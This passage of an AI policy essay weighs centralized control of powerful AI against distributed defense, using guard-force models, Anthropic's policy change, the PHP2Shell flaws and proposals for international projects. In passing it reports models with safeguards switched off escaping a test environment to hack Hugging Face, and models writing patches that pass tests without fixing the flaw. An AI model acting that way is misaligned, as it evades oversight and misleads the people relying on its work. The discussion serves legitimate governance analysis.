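People may also take bigger risks when they feel protected. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would make a rubber seal in one of its rockets fail. Managers approved the launch partly because the rocket had a second seal behind the first, but the cold disabled both. OpenAI may have made a similar mistake when it relied on an isolated test environment to contain models whose other safeguards were off, although it also needed to know what the models could do.

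Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will bypass any safeguard that gets in the way of their work, as the crews at Minot did to save time. Safeguards can also obstruct one another. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

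In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn accepts that extra guards can make each other less effective but argues that the overall result depends on numbers nobody has measured. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, six guards are together about 91 percent effective. If the reduction is 5 percent, they are over 99 percent effective.

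Bunn also points out that greater numbers can make each guard more useful. Guards who think they could win are less likely to run away. One traitor among five guards may decide a fight against three attackers, but one among twenty probably won't. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one person alone could cause a catastrophe.

A later simulation supports part of each view. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, found that hiring more guards could lower security if the number of infiltrators grew faster than the managers' ability to supervise the force. Shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone did not lower security. The simulation relies mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, not on data from real guard forces, so it can't show how strong these effects are. It suggests that a project should expand its vetting and supervision whenever it gives more people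 access.

Bunn's remedy was to measure performance in mock attacks, which nuclear sites already hold. AI developers could use them to look for shared causes of failure. Suppose a company stages 200 break-ins, and the access logs and the network monitor each miss 20 of them. If the two layers fail independently, about two break-ins should get past both. If ten do, the layers share a weakness, and the company should fix it before paying for a third layer. Real attackers may still try something that the testers did not think of.

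### Why layers help less against capture

Someone who captures the regime can order the staff to switch off safeguards that a thief would have to defeat. The new leaders can lift the limit on outgoing data, stop the logging and dismiss the auditors. If one director controls every layer, and a hostile faction has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over the director's office, adding layers can't bring the yearly chance that they all fail below 1 percent.

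Even after a group captures the regime, layered safeguards may slow it down, because employees have to carry out its orders and some may refuse or warn outsiders. Requiring several parties to approve any change also helps, unless the captors can replace all of those parties. Courts and voters can act from outside the regime.

Some safeguards can become useful to people who capture the regime. Access logs that would expose a thief can also identify an employee who gave documents to a journalist. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The secretary could use that power to stop a dangerous model, but a faction that controlled the department could use it against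 any developer that resisted.

A regime's rightful owners can remove safeguards too. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped this unilateral commitment.

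Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth and had given safety little attention. One company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, such as RAND's highest security level for model weights. An executive also argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

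Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. In the new version, it separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding.

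The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. That goes too far, because Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, and it kept them after the change. But the commitment to pause was supposed to restrain the company when it had the most to lose by stopping, and the company was able to remove it before then.

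Anthropic made the change openly, and anyone can compare the two versions. It had issued three more revisions by the end of May. The new policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic appoints the reviewers and could remove that requirement as well. It has less control over laws in California and New York that require leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, though a company can still rewrite its plan.

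## Whether distributed defense fails only in part and recovers

The best support for premise 4, that distributed defenders fail only in part and recover, is that no single capture disables them all. A faction that captures a control regime can switch off every safeguard the regime runs. But if 500 hospitals each look after their own computers, an intruder who breaks into one has to start again at the next. While the first hospital repairs its systems, the others keep working and can take some of its patients.

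Defenders can also learn from one another's losses. Suppose a gang uses the same trick to break into five of a country's 500 hospitals each day, and the first victims' warning takes three days to reach the rest. The gang gets into 15 hospitals and the other 485 block it, so the country loses 3 percent of its protection. The victims can recover without an election or a court ruling because each controls its own machines. The intruders also gain no power over the people making the repairs, so their entrenchment rate is close to zero.

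All this assumes that the warning arrives in time, that the hospitals can act on it, and that the gang can't use its trick on all 500 at once.

### Published weights and permanent release

A small organization that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do needs capable AI. It can buy supervised access to a model on a company's servers, but the company can refuse to serve it. It can also run an open-weight model itself, as Hugging Face did in July when commercial models' safeguards blocked its investigators.

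A developer can't recall or correct weights it has published. If it learns that a model gives dangerous advice about toxins, it can correct the version on its own servers for every user that afternoon, but copies that other people hold will keep giving the same advice.

Each release therefore permanently raises the minimum capability available to attackers. It does the same for defenders, and a captured government would find it very hard to take the model away from them. The loss of control is irreversible, but it is only partial because developers can still withhold stronger models. These losses add up, so distributed defenses have to keep improving as open models do.

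*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay, extends the worry from single models to control in general. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. The essay argues that the more widely AI spreads early on, the more invasive and less effective any later enforcement will be. A government that changed its mind after five years of open access might have to police thousands of groups instead of a handful of companies.

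### Opening a closed system later

Supporters of central control can argue from option value that society should keep a model closed until it knows how dangerous the model is, because people can open the model later but can't undo that decision.

A gatekeeper can widen access, as Anthropic did with its models for finding software flaws. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and another restricted program into three tiers of access so that more defenders could use such models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April and regretted it by October, it could not have restricted access again. For any one model, though, the choice between restricting and widening access lasts only a short time, because open-weight models are only months behind.

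The reply is that closure can also become irreversible if the controllers entrench themselves. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, compares central control to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian regimes, and warns that centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future. The essay also points out that governments have used real threats to take away freedoms. In the McCarthy period, for example, there were many Soviet spies, but in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. The people who decide when to open a closed system also benefit from keeping it closed, and they can usually find a reason to delay.

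The earlier example of option value can include this risk. Publishing a model at once was worth 4 units on average, and waiting a year for test results was worth 8, on the assumption that the holder would publish if the results were good. Let q be the chance that the holder entrenches itself during that year and never publishes. If the public then loses only the benefits of publication, waiting is worth 8(1 − q), which is more than 4 as long as q is below 50 percent. If the entrenched holder also does harm worth 20 units, then

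value of waiting = 8(1 − q) − 20q = 8 − 28q

and waiting is better only if q is below one in seven, or about 14 percent.

The value of q is probably tiny for a company that has several close rivals and holds back one model for six months, but it could easily exceed 14 percent for a single project with no rivals and an automated army. Option value is therefore a good reason for one developer among several to delay a release, but a poor reason to create a monopoly.

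### Shared weaknesses

Defenders who work independently may still depend on the same software. About 70 percent of websites run on PHP, a free programming language. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and resources. Millions of website owners, from bloggers to governments, rely on that group to find and fix flaws in PHP itself.

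The beta-factor model describes this problem for layers inside one regime, but it can also occur across a whole society. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, there will be about 50 a year and hardly ever more than 80. Now suppose one of those five percentage points comes from a flaw in software that all the hospitals use. The average is still about 50, but about once in a hundred years all 1,000 fail together. No hospital can then take another's patients, and the failure is total until somebody fixes the software.

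AI models could become another shared weakness. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to repair six serious software flaws under various conditions. The models rarely produced a patch that blocked every known attack without changing how the software behaved. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying fault. Newer models have since replaced those two and may do better. But if a thousand organizations ask the same model to repair the same code, many of them could end up with the same vulnerability.

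### Harms that need only one gap

When a criminal breaks into one of 1,000 hospitals, the other 999 are unharmed. For some other harms, one successful attack is enough to cause the full damage. If 1,000 sites each stop an attack 99.9 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them stop it is 37 percent. Even if each site is 99.99 percent reliable, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10 percent.

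Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns technologies of this kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or gray, meaning beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would use it, and no city could defend itself against all of them. The two main ways he sees to live with such a technology are policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can restrain states. Both would concentrate power. Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't claim that it contains one.

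If someone does draw one, premise 4 is false, because if one defender fails, they all do. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes the same objection to Buterin's d/acc program, which would have to work against every cheap weapon, while an attacker needs only one that gets through. The essay argues that starting two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for two, and warns that monitoring and antibiotics might fail against mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

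Buterin replies that cheap, general defenses can make the world less vulnerable. An air filter, for example, removes germs that nobody has identified yet, so its owner doesn't have to guess what an attacker will release.

Filters can also stop an outbreak without being in every building. Suppose each infected person would infect three others without filters, and filters cut transmission by 75 percent where they are installed. If a share c of buildings have filters and people mix evenly among them, each case leads to 3 × (1 − 0.75c) new cases. With filters in 70 percent of buildings, that number is about 1.4 and the disease spreads. Above about 89 percent, it is less than one and the outbreak dies out, even if a tenth of buildings have no filters. A general defense can keep an attack on an undefended place from becoming a catastrophe, but only if it is cheap enough for nearly everyone to install.

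Buterin expects software to eventually favor defenders too. If AI that finds flaws is openly available, developers can run it before they release their software, which leaves attackers little to find. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker would find many flaws if no one else had such a tool. He also admits that his biological defenses don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks neither could give an attacker a sudden, clean victory.

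One commenter on the essay about offense-dominant weapons can't imagine any weapon that would let a terrorist cell defeat an army, and points out that drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. But Bostrom sets a much lower threshold for devastation, such as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, and an army could survive a plague that killed that many people. Cheap, general defenses would reduce the number of technologies that could cause devastation on this scale, but nobody can show that they would eliminate all of them.

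A sudden jump in AI capability would leave defenders less time to adapt. An attacker can adopt a new method much sooner than a hospital can, even if new methods take decades to spread through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the 2025 Knight Institute essay.

### How fast defenders repair known flaws

Software security in 2026 offers some evidence of how quickly distributed defenders act. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public, reusable ledger of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. The company or an outside security firm reports each flaw privately to the people who maintain the code. A May message on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026) gives an earlier version of the ledger's figures.

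| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Over those five and a half months, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month from an average backlog of about 3,000, a recovery rate of roughly 3 percent a month. At that rate, a reported flaw would wait an average of about two and a half years for a patch.

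The estimate is rough. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals in November, so the two columns don't match exactly. Some of the reports are also wrong or unimportant. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

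VulnCheck, a security company, also counted far fewer repairs than Anthropic, with 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. Between September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. Anthropic's higher figure includes any patch it knows of, even when the maintainers never replied to the report. However, Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source projects and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the ledger doesn't show how many have.

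The main shortage is of people to check and fix flaws. By November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that progress depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, and no longer on how fast they could find them. Wide access to capable AI therefore doesn't produce recovery by itself. It may help attackers first, because an attacker may need only one new flaw, while maintainers have to work through them all.

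So far, attackers seem to have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. But that count covers only public flaws, and attackers may have used others without anyone noticing.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Defenders move much faster when a flaw is dangerous enough. Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. They were in parts of the language that handle nearly every request, so they threatened much of the web at once.

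| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer found the first signs of one flaw, but work on a fix stalled |
| August 11, 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that attackers could exploit it |
| October 17 | Someone tried an attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| October 20 | The flaws' identification numbers leaked |
| October 21 | PHP released fixes, a day earlier than planned |
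| October 25 | Researchers found signs that attackers had taken over 25 servers |
| November 19 | PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix |

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the two-year delay a "structural failure". The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because each option would break other software or create a new weakness. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw, and the few developers who understood that part of the code had other work. After August 11 the foundation made the fix its top security priority, and it took 71 days.

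During those ten weeks, the people who knew about the flaws kept them secret while they prepared patches for the largest web hosting companies. The secret came out shortly before the planned release, and at least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that the attempt on October 17 came through an anonymizing network. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

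As a stopgap, defenders could block suspicious requests before they reached PHP or take their sites offline. CrowdSec, a company whose customers share information about attacks, had a blocking rule in place almost four hours before the official fix. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that 771 organizations in 73 countries had used the company's software to block attempts by October 25. These are the vendor's own figures, but they illustrate how defenders can benefit from information about attacks on others. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) recounts that governments across Europe also pulled servers offline. The governments lost the use of those servers for a time, but attackers could no longer reach the machines.

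The expected wave of break-ins did not come. By October 26, nobody had reported mass exploitation, although decoy servers run by a Dutch research group had received more than 50,000 attack requests from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Thirty-five attacks succeeded on another researcher's decoys, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. The largest reported campaign that Tsai describes took over 25 servers, some in a system connected to the US government. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

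Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the outcome partly to the secrecy and partly to the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. SC Media UK reports that Trail of Bits, a security company, had privately built an attack that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers. If a criminal had built and shared such an attack first, many more defenders might have failed in the same week.

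Recovery also took more than one round of patches. Another flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP scheduled its fix for November 19, almost four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). One of the patches released that day completed an October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a flaw that reopened the same line of attack. PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, so some sites won't recover until their owners upgrade.

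The case supports premise 4 for software, since even a flaw that most of the web shared led to only a small number of known break-ins. But the defense was partly centralized. One small team wrote the fix, a few insiders controlled who learned of the flaws, and OpenAI was among those who found the path to an attack. The secrecy was a form of central control, and when it failed, the loss was partial because large hosting companies had already had time to prepare.

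### Biological and military harm

Recovery from a software attack depends on advantages that defenders may not have elsewhere. Millions of servers can download a patch within hours, while each dose of a vaccine has to be made and delivered. A website owner can also shut down a server for a day and restore lost data from a backup, whereas a city waiting for a treatment can't reverse deaths or shut down its hospitals and food supply.

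A pathogen also spreads from its victims to others, including people who took precautions. Most of the PHP attackers had to send a new request to each server, so a site that blocked the request was safe even if other sites were compromised. A computer worm spreads more like a disease, and WannaCry and NotPetya did far more damage than anyone has reported from the PHP flaws. No worm appeared in October, which is one more reason not to treat the PHP case as a forecast.

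Decoy servers let defenders watch real attacks without risking anything important, but nobody can safely run the same test with an engineered virus or an invasion. Estimates of how well distributed defenses would work against these threats therefore depend on models, exercises and past disasters, none of which involved attackers with advanced AI.

In a war, the attacker can also prevent recovery. An intruder in one hospital's network can't stop other hospitals from installing a patch, but an occupying army can seize a country's drone factories and arrest the people who know how to rebuild them.

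## How the case for distributed defense changes

The PHP flaws of October 2026 led to few known break-ins, but maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. Nobody knows how well distributed defenders would cope with an engineered plague or an invasion. The argument for distributed defense therefore depends heavily on how bad central failure is. The evidence on theft, capture and layered safeguards suggests that central failure is usually less bad than premises 1 to 3 imply.

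### How much of each premise survives

Theft that can be contained weakens premise 2, that all protection is lost at once. If an outsider only gains use of a model, the owner can cut off access and the regime loses almost nothing. Theft of the weights does more damage, but the regime usually loses only a few months of control over one model. Premise 3 is still true of the stolen copy, which nobody can recall. The premise may also be true of the regime's lead, if a rival state uses the stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

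Reversible capture weakens premise 3, that nobody can undo the loss. Over the last 30 years, 73 percent of slides away from democracy were reversed, though a stricter study found that most recoveries lasted less than five years. Premise 2 still holds, because captors can withdraw all the protection for as long as they stay in power. Past rulers also depended on people who could refuse orders, so their record is weak evidence about captors who can use AI instead.

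Layered safeguards weaken premise 1, that protection depends on one point. Even with a shared weakness, the four layers in the earlier example failed together about a tenth as often as a single layer would. But layers do little against someone who has seized control of the regime and can order the staff to switch them all off.

The objection still holds in a narrower form, because all three premises can be true of a capture by people who control every safeguard, have AI that obeys them and face no rival strong enough to remove them. Critics of central control have good reason to fear such a capture, but a leaked password or a stolen model is not one.

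### Replace, back up or help restore

People who prefer distributed defense may want it to replace central control, so that nobody decides who may use dangerous AI. They may instead want it as a backup, so that hospitals and water companies still have some protection when central control fails. Or they may want independent institutions strong enough to help restore the regime after someone has seized it.

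The claim that distributed defense should replace central control needs the most support. Its proponents have to show that society would be safer without any central control, even against weapons that need to get past only one defender. Much of the claim's appeal came from comparing the partial failures of distributed defense with the total failure of central control, and that comparison is now much weaker.

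The case for a backup requires only that central control sometimes fails and that other defenses reduce the harm when it does. Even a two-week breach justifies some preparation. The evidence that people can contain theft strengthens this case, because distributed defenders do much of that work. After the theft of the NSA's hacking tools, Microsoft wrote the patch, but the owners of millions of computers had to install it.

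*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to controlling how AI spreads. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats resilience as an extra layer on top of technical safeguards, but describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

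Distributed defenses such as air filters and patched servers protect people from attacks, but they can't remove a faction that has captured a licensing board. That requires a different kind of distribution, in which courts, legislatures, rival companies or other states have power of their own. People who reversed captures in the past usually worked through institutions that the captors did not fully control. A government that weakens those institutions to make central control more effective also makes any capture of that control harder to reverse.

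Central control can in turn back up distributed defense. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that publishing a model's weights does not let most people run it at scale, because that takes specialized chips they can't afford. Those chips are usually in large data centers, where a government could still intervene if an open-weight model proved dangerous. Intervening would become harder if people learned to run large models across thousands of privately owned computers.

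### A ten-year comparison

One way to test whether distributed defense should replace central control is to compare their chances of a permanent total loss. Suppose a regime has a 5 percent chance of failing each year. The chance that it fails at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. If every failure is total and permanent, as the objection assumes, 40 percent is also the chance of permanent total loss. Otherwise,

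yearly chance of permanent total loss = yearly chance of failure × share of failures that are total × share of total failures that become permanent

The table assumes that 30 percent of failures are total. The shares that become permanent depend on whether recovery or entrenchment happens first, assuming a mean of 12 months for recovery and either six months or ten years for entrenchment. All the inputs are illustrative.

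| Assumption | Yearly chance of permanent total loss | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure is total and permanent | 5% | 40% |
| 30% are total, and 67% of those become permanent | 1% | About 10% |
| 30% are total, and 9% of those become permanent | 0.14% | About 1.4% |

Treating every failure as total and permanent therefore overstates the ten-year risk about fourfold if captors entrench quickly and about thirtyfold if they entrench slowly.

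Distributed defense is better on this measure only if its own risk of permanent total loss is lower than the centralized regime's. On the objection's assumption, that means a risk below 5 percent a year. The threshold falls to 1 percent if captors entrench quickly and to about 0.14 percent if they entrench slowly. Suppose distributed defense has a risk of 0.5 percent a year, or 4.9 percent over ten years. That annual risk is about half that of a regime whose captors entrench quickly, but more than three times that of one whose captors entrench slowly.

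The comparison favors central control in one respect, because it assumes that nothing else can cause a permanent loss while the regime is working. A state outside the regime might still release a plague, and a fair comparison would add that risk to the regime's total. The comparison also leaves out harms short of permanent loss. A society that never loses all its protection could still suffer more attacks each year than one with a gatekeeper.

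### Which inputs matter most

Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them roughly doubles the risk. Their importance therefore depends on how far wrong each could be.

The share of total failures that become permanent matters most. It was 9 percent with slow entrenchment and quick recovery, but could reach 95 percent if AI reversed those speeds. Nobody can narrow that range by waiting to observe several permanent failures. Historians can measure how long countries took to recover from past captures, but none of those cases involved a faction with a loyal AI workforce trying to entrench itself.

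Nobody knows the yearly chance of failure well either, partly because some thefts go undetected. A perfect record would reveal little at first, since a regime with a 5 percent yearly chance of failure has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years without a failure. People can still learn about the yearly chance from small failures and staged attacks.

The 30 percent figure for the share of failures that are total is a guess, but the true share can be at most about three times as large. The known thefts of 2026 were partial, but thefts usually are, so this is weak evidence about captures.

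The risk of distributed defense is just as uncertain. It depends mainly on whether someone invents a weapon that succeeds by getting past only one defender, and no record of past attacks can rule that out. Two people who agree about all past events could therefore still reach opposite conclusions, because one expects whoever captures a centralized regime to need ten years to entrench themselves and the other expects six months.

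### How independent institutions speed recovery

The benefits of the two strategies don't simply add up when a society has both, because each affects how well the other works. Suppose captors entrench themselves in six months on average. If independent courts, companies and states with their own AI cut the mean recovery time from 12 months to six, the chance that a capture becomes permanent falls from 67 percent to 50 percent. The ten-year risk in the example falls from about 10 percent to about 7 percent.

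Other states can help only if they don't depend on the captured project. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. They warn that American or Chinese suppliers may restrict service to countries that rely on their AI, or withhold their strongest models. They suggest that mid-sized economies pool their computers, researchers and data. They think such a coalition could probably build leading models within a few years, but would need far more investment to keep up afterward.

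Each new holder of a powerful model might misuse it or could have it stolen. In the example, wider access speeds recovery, but it stops being worthwhile if it raises the yearly chance of failure from 5 percent to more than 6.7 percent. Courts and auditors add little of this risk, because a judge can order a company to stop without holding a copy of its model. Letting more institutions inspect or halt a project is therefore safer than giving each of them the weights.

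### How central control can buy time

Central control can help distributed defenders by giving them time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which lasts from the first model with a dangerous ability until that ability is widely available. Governments could use it to train power grid operators, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. They could lengthen it by slightly delaying open releases or learning to forecast dangerous abilities earlier.

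Toner opposes trying to extend the gap indefinitely, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A regime that kept trying to control the same level of ability would gain more and more power over ordinary people, which would make its capture more dangerous. Toner concedes that a short buffer may not prevent catastrophe if AI advances very fast, and she does not offer it as an answer to AI that takes control itself.

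Whether the time is useful depends on another race, between defenders who are preparing and attackers who are looking for an equivalent model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that selected defenders finish first. If both sides work at constant rates and no public release cuts the race short,

chance that defenders finish first = attackers' mean time ÷ (attackers' mean time + defenders' mean time)

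Suppose attackers need six months on average to obtain an equivalent model. At the pace of repairs in Anthropic's ledger, maintainers would take about 30 months to patch a reported flaw, so they would finish first one time in six. If maintainers took three months, they would finish first two times in three. Extending defenders' exclusive access doesn't help much if attackers have another source. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A year of exclusive access gives defenders an 11 percent chance of finishing first, and unlimited exclusive access would barely raise that chance.

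Restricting access can also delay defenders more than attackers. A state or a rich criminal group may steal a model, distill one or use a foreign one, while a small hospital has none of these options. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls it an "offensive overhang" when defenders lack the latest capabilities while leading states and companies race ahead. It also predicts that tight restrictions would significantly reduce misuse, so widening access would give up some of that protection.

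Commey weighs these effects in a model with four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 44 percent, the head start in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent, and nearly unrestricted weights in 7 percent. These are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, controlled access did best in 32 percent, nearly as often as open weights with safeguards.

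The model includes a one-time loss if someone captures or breaks into the controlled system. Controlled access came out best in 26 percent of the cases where this loss was small but in only 13 percent of those where it was large. Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders each take to obtain a substitute. Commey would avoid wasting a head start by tying it to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organizations that can't install the fixes themselves.

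### Short restrictions while society prepares

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience but accept some restrictions. In the 2026 Knight Institute essay, they ask for a stronger justification when a government acts before harm has appeared, when the burden falls on people who did not cause the harm, and when officials bypass normal lawmaking.

They consider voluntary testing before a model's release and controls on chip exports fairly modest measures, and think the testing could give defenders time. Licenses for each new model or limits on open weights would need far more justification. They want supporters of such measures to state beforehand where the controls would stop, because they expect each advance in AI to bring demands for more. Their position is close to replacing central control with distributed defense, using short restrictions to help with preparation. It works only if governments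 invest in resilience, and they admit that Washington has mostly failed to do so.

### One project or several under a common authority

In a 2024 note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson considered whether Western countries should merge their AI developers into one project. Their best guess was that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they were very unsure. They thought the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects.

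One of their mixed designs has a central project that only trains basic models and tests them for safety. The project would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The other design keeps several developers but requires each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

Capture of the approval body would be less dangerous than capture of a single project, because the body's captors would not hold any models themselves. They could still create a monopoly by refusing permission to every developer except a friendly one. A single project's captors would already have the strongest model. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that internal checks would restrain such a project, because its leaders could reverse them by changing policy, whereas several developers would have to compete to survive.

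They also suggested making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would keep rivals close enough to intervene, but it would also create more copies that thieves could steal. They prefer several projects partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks rogue AI or the spread of catastrophic weapons is much more likely might accept a greater risk of capture.

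### MacAskill's international project

MacAskill tentatively favors a single AGI project run by a coalition of democracies. Under his plan, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), member countries would stop training leading models outside the project. He wants the project to have at least a short monopoly so that its developers can slow down at dangerous moments, when even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

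The plan distributes power within the monopoly. The United States and eight other founding members would divide the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The treaty would be temporary, with a final agreement due within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first.

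Splitting the weights would make a stored copy much harder to steal. If each country had an independent 10 percent chance of losing its part, a thief would have about one chance in 16,000 of collecting six. But the split doesn't protect a running model, so a government that seized a working data center could get around it. The kill switches are meant for that case. But a nervous or captured member might use one to shut down the project needlessly, though the others could probably reverse that.

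The voting rules would protect less if the faction took over the United States, which would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two thirds, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes the draft treaty, lists enforcing the members' agreements as one of them. The United States could therefore block a vote to enforce the treaty against itself, and the other members would have to rely on the kill switches or on outside pressure. MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept the switches. He mentions an alternative in which each founding member would own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

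He has become more hesitant about the whole idea since writing the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will accelerate its own development only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will keep AI aligned with its makers' intentions. If both are true, a monopoly would prevent less danger but would still concentrate power.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. They would develop AI to defend people against rogue AI, sharing their progress with one another but keeping much of it from the public. Governments would provide most of the money, and the rules would forbid using the results for military or economic dominance. If one country's democracy collapsed, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the other laboratories would have systems of comparable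 strength.

The network would reduce the danger of capture but increase the danger of theft. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 5 percent chance a year of letting a thief copy the methods they all share. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is 23 percent. If each laboratory also has an independent 5 percent chance a year of being captured, all five would be captured in the same year only about once in three million years. Even if a tenth of captures had a cause that affected every laboratory, such as a war, the chance of losing all five would be only about half a percent a year. The network therefore suits people who worry more about a ruler who can't be removed than about theft.

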